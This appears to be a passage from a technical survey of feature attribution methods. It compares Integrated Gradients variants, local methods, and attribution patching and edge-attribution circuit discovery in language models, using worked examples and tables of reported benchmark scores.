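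For the gloves, the gradient is $(1,0)$ along the segment and the credits are $(0.58, 0.42)$. The credit to $x_2$ doesn't show that right gloves matter, because $x_2$ gets 0.42 for every $h_k$, including $h_0$, which does not use $x_2$. The method gives some credit to every feature, whether or not the function uses it. It also loses the sign of a feature's effect. For $x_1 - x_2$ at $(2,1)$, it returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, which satisfies No-Cancellation Completeness but doesn't show that $x_2$ lowers the output.

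Across eleven networks, Myana and colleagues report attributions about 47 times more stable than the next-best method's and about 24% better at locating the object. Their method's lead on tests that rank pixels was only 0.44%. Part of the gain in stability probably comes from spreading weight evenly, since the weights stay close to uniform by design on flat and saturated stretches. A map that gave every pixel the same credit would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing.

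## The argument for staying close to the input

The methods in the last three sections try to improve on IG by computing gradients at other points between a reference and the input. The opposing view is that most of these points make an explanation worse because they are off-distribution, where training barely constrains the gradient. The gradient there can be large without reflecting anything the model does with real images, but a path method still adds it to the attribution.

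Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about Shapley-Shubik in 2017, but it applies to IG's dimmed photographs too.

### Local Attribution

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, consider a four-feature input, $(6, 8, 6, 10)$, and a reference point of zeros. The midpoint of IG's segment is $(3, 4, 3, 5)$, which they say the model would almost never receive in use. They also argue that once the important features have changed, nobody can sensibly rank the others. For example, if we remove the cat from a photograph, it is hard to say which remaining pixels matter more for "cat".

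They define a point as off-distribution if the model's decision there differs from its decision at the original input. Since they can't know in advance which features hold the decision in place, they keep all of them close to their original values. Feature $i$ has to stay within

$$|\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{x_i}{s}$$

In the experiments, $s = 20$, so each feature can move by at most 5% of its value. For a mid-gray color photograph, the corners of the resulting box are about 10 units from the input, while SmoothGrad's copies at 15% noise are 58 units away.

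Averaging over random points in the box would not work, because to first order the changes cancel, as they did in SmoothTaylor. Local Attribution searches the box instead:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is high when the model gives the original class a low probability.
2. Move every feature by $\varepsilon_i/2$ in the direction that raises the loss, and credit it with its slope times the distance moved.
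3. Compute the gradient at the new point, use it to take a fresh step from the original input, and repeat.
4. Do the same for other classes, starting with the most likely, but move toward each class instead of away from the original one.

Steps 2 and 3 are "untargeted" and step 4 is "targeted". These terms come from adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier give a different answer. The paper's equations define the targeted step as described here, but its pseudocode reverses the sign.

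Each untargeted step moves a feature in the direction of its own slope, so for a positive feature value the credit is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_i}{2}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right| = \frac{x_i}{2s}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right|$$

where $L$ is the loss. Apart from the constant, this is the absolute value of gradient-times-input, computed for the loss and averaged over nearby points. It is never negative, so it cannot separate features that support the class from features that count against it. The credits add up to roughly the rise in loss inside the box, not to the difference in output from a reference point.

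### The reported gains

Zhu and colleagues compared Local Attribution with eleven other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. They report that it improved the insertion score by 38.21% and the deletion score by 11.52% on average. Both figures match the average gain over only two of the eleven methods, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) and AttEXplore. These two methods also use adversarial attacks, but follow them until the network's decision changes.

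| Method | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | MaxViT-T insertion | MaxViT-T deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.124 | 0.023 | 0.464 | 0.163 |
| AGI | 0.415 | 0.062 | 0.521 | 0.245 |
| AttEXplore | 0.324 | 0.055 | 0.407 | 0.251 |
| Local Attribution | 0.520 | 0.049 | 0.671 | 0.233 |

Local Attribution has the best insertion score on all four networks. On deletion, where lower is better, SmoothGrad and Guided IG beat it on all four, and plain IG beats it on three.

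Zhu and colleagues give insertion more weight than deletion, because deletion soon removes the important features, after which they consider attributions meaningless. But insertion starts with those features missing, so their objection applies at least as strongly to it. *Making Sense of Dependence* preferred deletion because it tests the model close to the actual image. Someone who accepts the argument for staying close to the input should therefore give more weight to deletion, the score on which Local Attribution does worse.

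The size of the insertion gain also depends on how the test ranks pixels. Earlier code ranked each color channel separately. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a mistake and rank all the values together. When they repeat the test with the earlier ranking in an appendix, the average insertion gain over AGI and AttEXplore is about 9% instead of 38%, and AttEXplore has the better deletion score on all four networks.

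When the box size was varied on Inception-v3, insertion was best at $s = 10$, a box twice as wide as the one in the main experiments, and deletion kept getting worse as the box shrank. Local Attribution stays close to the input, but these results do not suggest that closer is always better.

### What the small box leaves out

Defining off-distribution by the model's decision is convenient, but it doesn't measure whether an input is unlike the training data. Suppose the glove shop's model decides whether the shop can sell a pair. A day with no left gloves is ordinary, yet it counts as off-distribution because the answer changes from yes to no. Conversely, static that a classifier labels "cat" counts as in-distribution when we are explaining a photograph of a cat.

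The definition also excludes everything beyond the decision boundary, which other methods try to explain. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) extends AttEXplore to AttEXplore++ and argues that the features that matter are the ones that shift the decision. AttEXplore++ can be compared with Local Attribution under the earlier ranking because both papers report nearly the same scores for most of the older methods. AttEXplore++ has the better insertion score on Inception-v3 (0.534 against 0.496) and VGG16, while Local Attribution does better on ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T (0.676 against 0.637). Crossing the boundary therefore does not seem to hurt insertion scores much.

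Local Attribution's lead author has also defended attribution based on the decision boundary. In *ABE*, a toolkit that combines 17 attribution methods, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that when two very similar inputs get different outputs, the small differences between them can be the key reason.

Local Attribution may still cross the decision boundary. For a mid-gray pixel, each step is a little over 1% of the pixel range, and adversarial changes of that size can fool an ordinary image classifier. The pseudocode never checks whether the decision has changed, so the box limits the distance but does not guarantee that the points are in-distribution by the paper's definition.

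Making the box proportional to the feature's value brings back a problem that IG has with a black reference image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel has a box of zero width and gets no credit, however much the model relies on its being black. Many image models use centered pixel values, where zero is the average color, so pixels of average color get no credit. The formula also needs an absolute value to work for darker pixels, because their values are negative. Still, when Zhu and colleagues compared the proportional box with one of constant width, the proportional box scored better on both tests.

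The most serious drawback of staying close to the input is saturation. In the first section's example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the output is flat above $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the box runs from 1.9 to 2.1, where the slope is zero everywhere, so $x$ gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. IG was designed to fix this failure. The paper's proof that Local Attribution satisfies Sensitivity covers changes in the loss inside the box, not changes relative to a reference point.

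The targeted steps help with a milder form of saturation, in which the classifier is 99% sure of its answer and the loss for that answer is nearly flat. The loss for a different class is still steep, because it depends on the gap between the two classes' raw scores. But if the raw scores are flat around the input, changing the target doesn't help.

For the gloves at $(1,3)$, the box covers 0.95 to 1.05 left gloves and 2.85 to 3.15 right gloves. It would reach the line $x_1 = x_2$ only if $s$ were 2 or less. Local Attribution therefore assigns zero to $x_2$ and, like IG, gives the same attributions for every function $h_k$.

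### Local Path Integration

The method in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* is also called local, but it works very differently. It is Expected Gradients with a restricted choice of reference points:

1. Run every training image through the model and record the raw class scores.
2. Group the images into a few neighborhoods with similar scores.
3. Divide the input's own neighborhood into smaller clusters and take one representative image from each.
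4. Draw reference images from these representatives, favoring larger clusters, and run Expected Gradients with them.

The paper motivates staying close to the input with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a reference point of zero, IG gives credits of $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The paper calls these credits misleading because $x_1$ has three times the slope of $x_2$ at both inputs. A reference point in the same linear region as the input would give $x_1$ three times the credit of $x_2$.

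IG's numbers still correctly describe how the output built up from zero, and $x_2$ contributed more at the start. Ancona and colleagues used two investments to illustrate this difference between local and global attribution.

*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) develops the same idea. The method starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and adjusts it until its class scores match the original's, while keeping every pixel at least a minimum distance from its original value. The aim is to produce a reference image in the same linear region as the input.

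But if a reference really is in the same region, the path no longer matters, because the gradient is constant. Every path gives each feature its slope times its change. If the region is flat, every attribution is zero. Completeness holds, but the class scores match, so there is almost no difference in output to divide among the features.

The credits also don't always reflect the slopes. Akhtar and Jalwana use a similar function with slopes 4 and 1, and state that any reference in the region gives credits in the ratio four to one. The ratio is four to one only if both features change by the same amount between the reference and the input. For the input $(4,4)$, the reference $(3,3)$ gives credits of $(4,1)$, but the reference $(2,3)$ gives $(8,1)$.

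Their method does score well. On ResNet-50 and 2,500 ImageNet images, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.531, compared with 0.371 for IG. Replacing IG's black reference with the photograph's average pixel value gave 0.465. With a black reference, their method scored only 0.381, so nearly all of the gain came from the choice of reference image.

Local Path Integration does not keep its references in one linear region either. It uses nine neighborhoods for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, so each neighborhood contains more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on average. Two photographs with similar class scores can differ at every pixel, and the images between them are still blends of the two. The method therefore does little about the off-distribution problem that motivates Local Attribution.

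The results, averaged over 50,000 images, fit this argument. With 20 references each, Local Path Integration had insertion scores of 0.487 on VGG-16 and 0.547 on ResNet-34, compared with 0.443 and 0.526 for Expected Gradients. Their deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.175 and 0.180 on VGG-16 and 0.257 and 0.259 on ResNet-34. The plain gradient, the most local method, had the best deletion score on ResNet-34, at 0.175, but a much lower insertion score than Local Path Integration. Local Path Integration's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation, since it did better with five references than Expected Gradients did with 20.

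### Do off-distribution gradients distort the credit?

None of these scores show directly that off-distribution gradients cause harm. Two papers from 2026 come closer.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, looked at the individual gradients that IG adds up in a Llama 3.2 language model. In their example, the word "Columbia" leads the model to predict "liberal", but IG gives too much influence to the first few tokens. They traced this to the start of the segment, where all the token embeddings are close to zero and the gradients are large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute these gradients to the "attention sink", the tendency of these models to attend heavily to early positions whatever the words are.

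They also compared IG, using 20 points, with gradient-times-input, which uses only the gradient at the real text. For six models on two datasets, they measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell after removing the top-ranked tokens. Gradient-times-input did clearly better in six of the twelve cases and IG in one, Gemma-3 4B on translation. In the other five, the two were within 0.01 of each other. This is good evidence that the rest of the path often adds nothing useful, although 20 points may be too few, as they would have been for Sundararajan and colleagues' translation network.

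The other paper, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, measured the gradients of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Their average size was 2.81 on the straight line and 1.12 on a route through the genotypes of real people. The gradients also varied almost ten times as much from step to step on the straight line. The two routes shared only 38% of their top 100 variants.

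The paper tested which ranking was better on artificial data with real human genetic correlations and 30 planted variants that caused the disease. The training set had 2,000 people. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the method ranked all the planted variants first and chance is about 0.02.

| Method | Variants interact | Variants add up independently |
|---|---|---|
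| IG | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| KernelSHAP, using real genotypes | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Cohort paths | 0.57 | 0.62 |

When the variants act independently, all three methods do about equally well, as expected, because a variant's credit in an additive model is the same on every path. When the variants interact, the straight line does much worse. This supports the off-distribution argument more directly than any insertion or deletion score, because the right answer is known. But KernelSHAP recovers most of the difference, even though it mixes one person's variants with another's, creating combinations that nobody carries. Passing through unrealistic inputs therefore does not by itself ruin an explanation.

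With only 200 people, close to the 217 in the real study, the scores for interacting variants fell to 0.19 for cohort paths and 0.11 for IG, so the paper warns against treating its real-data rankings as reliable evidence about individual variants.

Other methods learn what realistic inputs look like and keep the path near them, as *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) does with a generative model. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) instead splits a finished attribution into one part that points along the data and another that points away from it. In a user study with handwritten digits, people found the part along the data more structured. They did not know the images were explanations, so the study measured how the attributions look, not whether they match the model.

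Staying near real data is a different aim from staying near the input. A cohort path starts from a healthy person and ends at the patient, and the two can be far apart. If the model correctly classifies the healthy person, that starting point is off-distribution under Local Attribution's definition, even though the model was trained on that genotype.

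## Attribution inside language models, where components can be switched off

Researchers can test attributions more directly in language models than on images. They can replace a model's components one at a time, measure how much each replacement changes the output, and check whether a gradient method ranks the important components highly. In the glove example, IG's zero for the right gloves would count as a miss.

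The methods in this section score a model's components, usually attention heads or the neurons that process each token separately. Researchers also study edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. Randomized Path-Integration also took gradients inside the model, but used them to score words rather than components.

### Activation patching and its gradient shortcut

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In a common test, the clean prompt is a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", so the model no longer has a reason to prefer Mary over John. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, but overwrites one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation from the corrupted prompt.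 With $L$ for the model's loss, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, the effect of component $n$ is

$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

The corrupted prompt is the reference point. Unlike a black image, it is an ordinary input, so each component takes only values it would have on real text.

Every component needs its own forward pass, which quickly becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They study a shortcut that Neel Nanda proposed, attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient at the clean prompt:

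$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. Apart from the sign, this is IG with a single step, so it has the same problem with flat regions as the plain gradient.

### Two ways to miss a component

Attention heads have such flat regions. A head uses a softmax to turn the tokens' scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If only one token's score changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the score $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of about 0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of $12 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.03$. IG averages the slope over five points and gives 0.98.

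Kramár and colleagues fix this without integrating gradients along a path, by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched score and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other kind of miss occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so patching the component changes the loss by 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

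The proposed remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate each time, and averages the absolute values. If the model in this example had 36 layers and one later layer carried the whole indirect effect, GradDrop would raise the estimate from 0.1 to about 0.38. It needs roughly one backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components one by one in the order each method ranked them, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every other approximation they tried, including ones that patch groups of components. On a pair of factual prompts, it ranked many attention components far too low, but the softmax fix corrected most of these errors.

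The paper shows the misses on rank plots but gives no total, and the evidence that cancellation causes them is thin. For the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompt pairs also made GradDrop less useful, because the cancellations depend on the prompts.

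### A straight segment between two prompts

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same shortcut to edges. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. In Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the single gradient gives way to an average along a segment. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

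$$\big(z'_u - z_u\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\big)}{\partial v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings, and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. The program blends the embeddings, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues use only five. They suggest that five may be enough because two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because a good ranking may not need an accurate integral.

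Only the embeddings move in a straight line. Activations deeper in the model can follow a curve, but the formula multiplies their average gradient by their total change, as though they had moved at a constant rate. Completeness can therefore fail. Suppose an input $z$ goes from 0 to 1, a hidden activation is $h = z^2$ and the output is $h^2$. The output rises by 1, but its average slope with respect to $h$ over the blends is 2/3, so $h$ gets a score of only 2/3.

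The edge scores are used to pick out a circuit, a small set of edges that accounts for the model's behavior on a task. Hanna and colleagues test a circuit by running the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value. Faithfulness is 1 if, with this change, the model performs as well as it does intact, and 0 if it does no better than on the corrupted prompt.

On GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. EAP-IG's lead was about 0.1 for small circuits on choosing a later year, and at least 0.2 on naming the country for a capital. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to an essential edge from the embeddings to the first layer of neurons. On the Mary-and-John task, both methods leveled off at about 0.6, while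 circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG also did better than EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B wherever the two differed noticeably.

The middle of the segment seems to matter less than these results suggest. Hanna and colleagues also tested an average of two gradients, one at the clean prompt and one at the corrupted prompt, and EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject-verb agreement. The two-gradient average would fail in the sigmoid example, because the slope is as flat at −6 as at 6. Components that are flat at both ends apparently don't dominate the circuits in the tasks they tested, and most of the benefit comes from having a gradient somewhere other than the clean prompt.

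EAP-IG also did not estimate the exact patching effects consistently better than EAP. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all edges matched the exact ranking less closely. It did better among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

IG has a clearer advantage when the loss measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its original one. At the clean prompt that distance is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and EAP cannot rank anything. EAP-IG can still produce a ranking because the gradients at the blends are nonzero.

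### Sparse features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from features that are easier to interpret. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. A person judged which features in a classifier's circuit were irrelevant to its task, and switching these off made the classifier generalize better.

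Their version of IG interpolates the activations instead of the embeddings. It has to process the layers one after another, so the compute it needs grows with the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues found that it does about as well as EAP-IG on ordinary edges.

Sparse features also have a natural reference point, which Apollo Research could not find for ordinary hidden layers. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) sets features to zero and argues that this is principled because a feature, unlike a neuron, is active only when it moves part of the activation away from its average.

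Scores combined from many prompts can again cancel, since a component can help on one prompt and hurt on another. Apollo Research takes the root mean square of the attributions, and Kramár and colleagues average absolute values. Both methods prevent this cancellation but give up completeness.

### An adaptive path

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces EAP-IG's straight line with a path that depends on the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the corrupted activation. The aim is to leave flat regions early.

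The published update moves the activation by a distance of 1 per step, however far away the corrupted activation is. In the sigmoid example, five steps go from 6 to 1 and never reach −6. The method then multiplies the average slope by the full change of 12 and gets 0.89, compared with 0.98 for IG and 0.995 for the true change. It is not a path method in the strict sense, because it does not multiply each gradient by the distance moved.

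These are the faithfulness scores on the Mary-and-John task, in percent, for circuits with about 2.5% of the edges:

| Model | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 62.4 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |

EAP-GP's gain of almost 18 points on the smallest model shrinks to less than 2 on the largest. The gain also depends on circuit size. With 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, EAP-GP scored 41.1 and EAP-IG scored 42.5. For the year task, EAP-GP scored 99.8 and EAP-IG 97.6 in the main results, but in the appendix EAP-GP scored 98.98 and EAP-IG 99.45 at the same circuit size. EAP-GP took almost five times as long as EAP-IG.

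*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) later compared EAP-GP with EAP-IG on two models, one standard and one adversarially trained, and EAP-GP did worse. On the Mary-and-John task, the area under the faithfulness curve was −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP, against 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG. Selecting edges in a different way, which keeps the circuit connected, widened the gap.

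### The benchmark results

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare circuit-finding methods on shared tasks and models. Their main measure is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separates its edges from the rest. On that test, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

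| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Mary and John, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
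| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings performs best on average, but its lead over plain EAP is small. Across the eleven combinations of task and model, EAP-IG scores better than EAP on four, worse on three and the same on four. The average distance, where lower is better, is 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP, and EAP would be slightly ahead without the Mary-and-John task on Qwen. On the hardest task, difficult science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, EAP scored 0.18 and EAP-IG 0.22.

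Exact patching does badly on Qwen and on the known circuit, although it measures the effects that EAP estimates. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

Other methods change the backward pass instead of adding points along a path. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique that passes credit backward layer by layer, and needs no more passes than attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the same benchmark to test RelP as a replacement for IG in Llama 3.1 and found that RelP works well for edges.

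### Where the remaining error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series to attribution patching:

$$I(n) \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They find that most of the error comes from nonlinear layers after the component, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Local fixes therefore leave much of the error in place.

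In the sigmoid example, the extra term raises the estimate from 0.03 to only 0.21, because the curve is nearly flat at 6 in its second derivative too. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.99. Zhang and Wang compared this five-step version with IG on individual attention heads and other components. The errors below are for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

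| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five corrected steps | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, Mary and John | 14.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia 410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 3.5 | – |

Here IG moves one component's activation along its own segment and leaves everything else at its clean value. The integral then equals the patching effect exactly, by the argument behind completeness, and any other path between the two activations would give the same total. The error of about 40% on Gemma is therefore puzzling, because accuracy should depend only on the number of steps. Two different schemes give this error, which suggests that the cause isn't the choice of points but something else, such as rounding or a mismatch in what the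 experiment patched.

Attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that mattered most in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, and the corrected version found all 20. One head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction seems less useful for single components, because it takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each one, while patching the component directly gives the exact answer in a single forward pass. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components that a reliability score flags, but that score contains the same second-order term, so it requires most of the same computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes the more practical approach of patching a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates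 for the others.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the exact effects vary strongly from one input to another, and that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Patching also needs a suitable corrupted prompt, which is easy to write for sentences built from a template but much harder for natural text or tasks with several steps (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

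### Backup components and random subsets

Patching components one at a time can also miss ones that matter. Suppose a model computes $f = \max(h_1, h_2)$ and both components equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so patching gives each an effect of zero, even though setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that language models contain attention heads that back each other up in this way.

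Patching in the other direction finds them. If we start from the corrupted prompt and restore one clean activation at a time, restoring either component brings the output back to 1. But this direction fails for the gloves, because restoring only one kind of glove doesn't produce a sale. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that corrupting components finds everything in an AND gate and restoring them finds everything in an OR gate, but neither method finds everything in both kinds of gate.

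Setting $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.9$ makes the second component slightly weaker, which avoids the kink at the tie and shows how gradient methods compare.

| Method, with both components at 0 as the reference | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0.1 | 0 |
| Restore one at a time | 1 | 0.9 |
| Attribution patching (size of effect) | 1 | 0 |
| IG, moving both together | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.55 | 0.45 |

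IG misses the backup component, just as it missed the right gloves. Averaging the two orders gives that component a credit of 0.45, which counts as an error if one-at-a-time removal is the standard. The test can therefore lower a method's score for detecting a real backup component.

Researchers have tried random sampling inside language models, though mostly for other purposes. Kramár and colleagues tested several alternatives, including one that patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. If each subset contains half of the components, this gives 0.55 and 0.45 in the example. Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate differs from the one-at-a-time effect by an amount that depends on interactions. They treat this difference as bias, but it is what reveals backup components.

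Uniform gradient sampling, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is the method most similar to averaging over random paths. It randomly switches the other edges on or off, fades the edge being scored to a random degree, and takes the gradient with respect to the fading. Averaging this gradient over all degrees of fading gives the exact effect of removing the edge for that random setting of the others. In the benchmark, the method nearly matched EAP-IG on the Mary-and-John task but did worse on multiple choice, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. Because it also trains a mask that selects the circuit, its scores do not show how much random sampling helps on its own. None of these comparisons includes SmoothGrad or stick-breaking paths.

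Redundancy also occurs within a single attention head. If two tokens carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts weight to the other, and the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and changes the backward pass so that these scores still receive credit. It reports state-of-the-art results for finding circuits. But Zhang and Wang found that this method estimated single-component effects worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Both results can be right, because a method that credits redundant components should be worse at estimating the effect of removing one component at a time.

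## What the methods cost, and what the tests can show

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. The table shows how many gradient evaluations each method needs for one explanation. Its completeness column does not include the small errors from using a finite number of steps.

| Method | Where it computes gradients | Complete? | Settings to choose | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
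| Gradient | At the input | No | None | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | In a noisy shell around the input | No | Noise level, copies | About 50 |
| IG | On the segment | Yes | Reference point, steps | 20 to 300 |
| Reweighted IG | On the same segment | Depends on the weights | As IG, plus weights | Same as IG |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | On segments to noisy copies | For the average output over the copies | Those of both methods | 2,500 (50 copies, 50 steps each) |
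| Stick-breaking paths | On random monotone paths | Yes | Reference point, $\alpha$, paths, steps | About 900 (30 paths, 30 steps each) |
| Expected Gradients | On segments from training examples | Only on average | Dataset, draws | 1 per draw, often 50 or more |
| Randomized Path-Integration | On segments from noisy to real attention scores | No | Layer, draws, steps, selection measure | 720 (24 draws, 30 steps each) |
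| Guided IG | On one path that favors small gradients | Yes | Reference point, steps, anchors | 1 per step, in sequence |
| Local Attribution | In a small box around the input | No | Box size, steps, target classes | 1 per step and class |
| EAP-IG | On blends of two prompts | Not always | Prompts, steps | 5 for all edges together |

Two methods that need the same total computation can take different amounts of time to run. A GPU can process many of IG's steps, noisy copies or random paths at once, while Guided IG's steps have to run in sequence. But someone explaining thousands of images can run Guided IG on many of them side by side, and the running time then depends only on the total computation.

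In the Spectral IG experiments, a data-center GPU computed about 200 gradients per second. At that rate, 2,500 gradients take 12.5 seconds per image, or about 174 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Ten GPUs would finish in about 17 hours, but the total computation would be the same.

### What extra samples buy

If single samples have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ independent samples has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. Going from 50 noisy copies to 200 therefore halves the standard error, and going from 50 to 5,000 divides it by ten.

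Evenly spaced steps are usually more accurate than random ones. In the first section's ReLU example, the true credit was 1 and IG with 25 evenly spaced steps gave 0.96. With 25 random positions on the same segment, the standard error would be 0.2, five times IG's error.

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, compared 8 to 128 steps and found that Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) was more sensitive to the choice than IG. IDGI reweights IG by dividing each step's change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. They also saw stark differences between Guided IG's maps from a GPU and from a CPU, perhaps because small rounding errors can change its adaptive path.

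Finding a hidden region is harder than averaging out noise. Suppose a share $p$ of random paths enters the region. All $n$ paths miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of entering it at least once requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If each path independently has probability $p = 0.01$ of entering a region, 299 paths are needed for a 95% chance that at least one enters it. At 30 steps per path, that takes 8,970 gradient evaluations. With the default of 30 stick-breaking paths, the chance is 26%.

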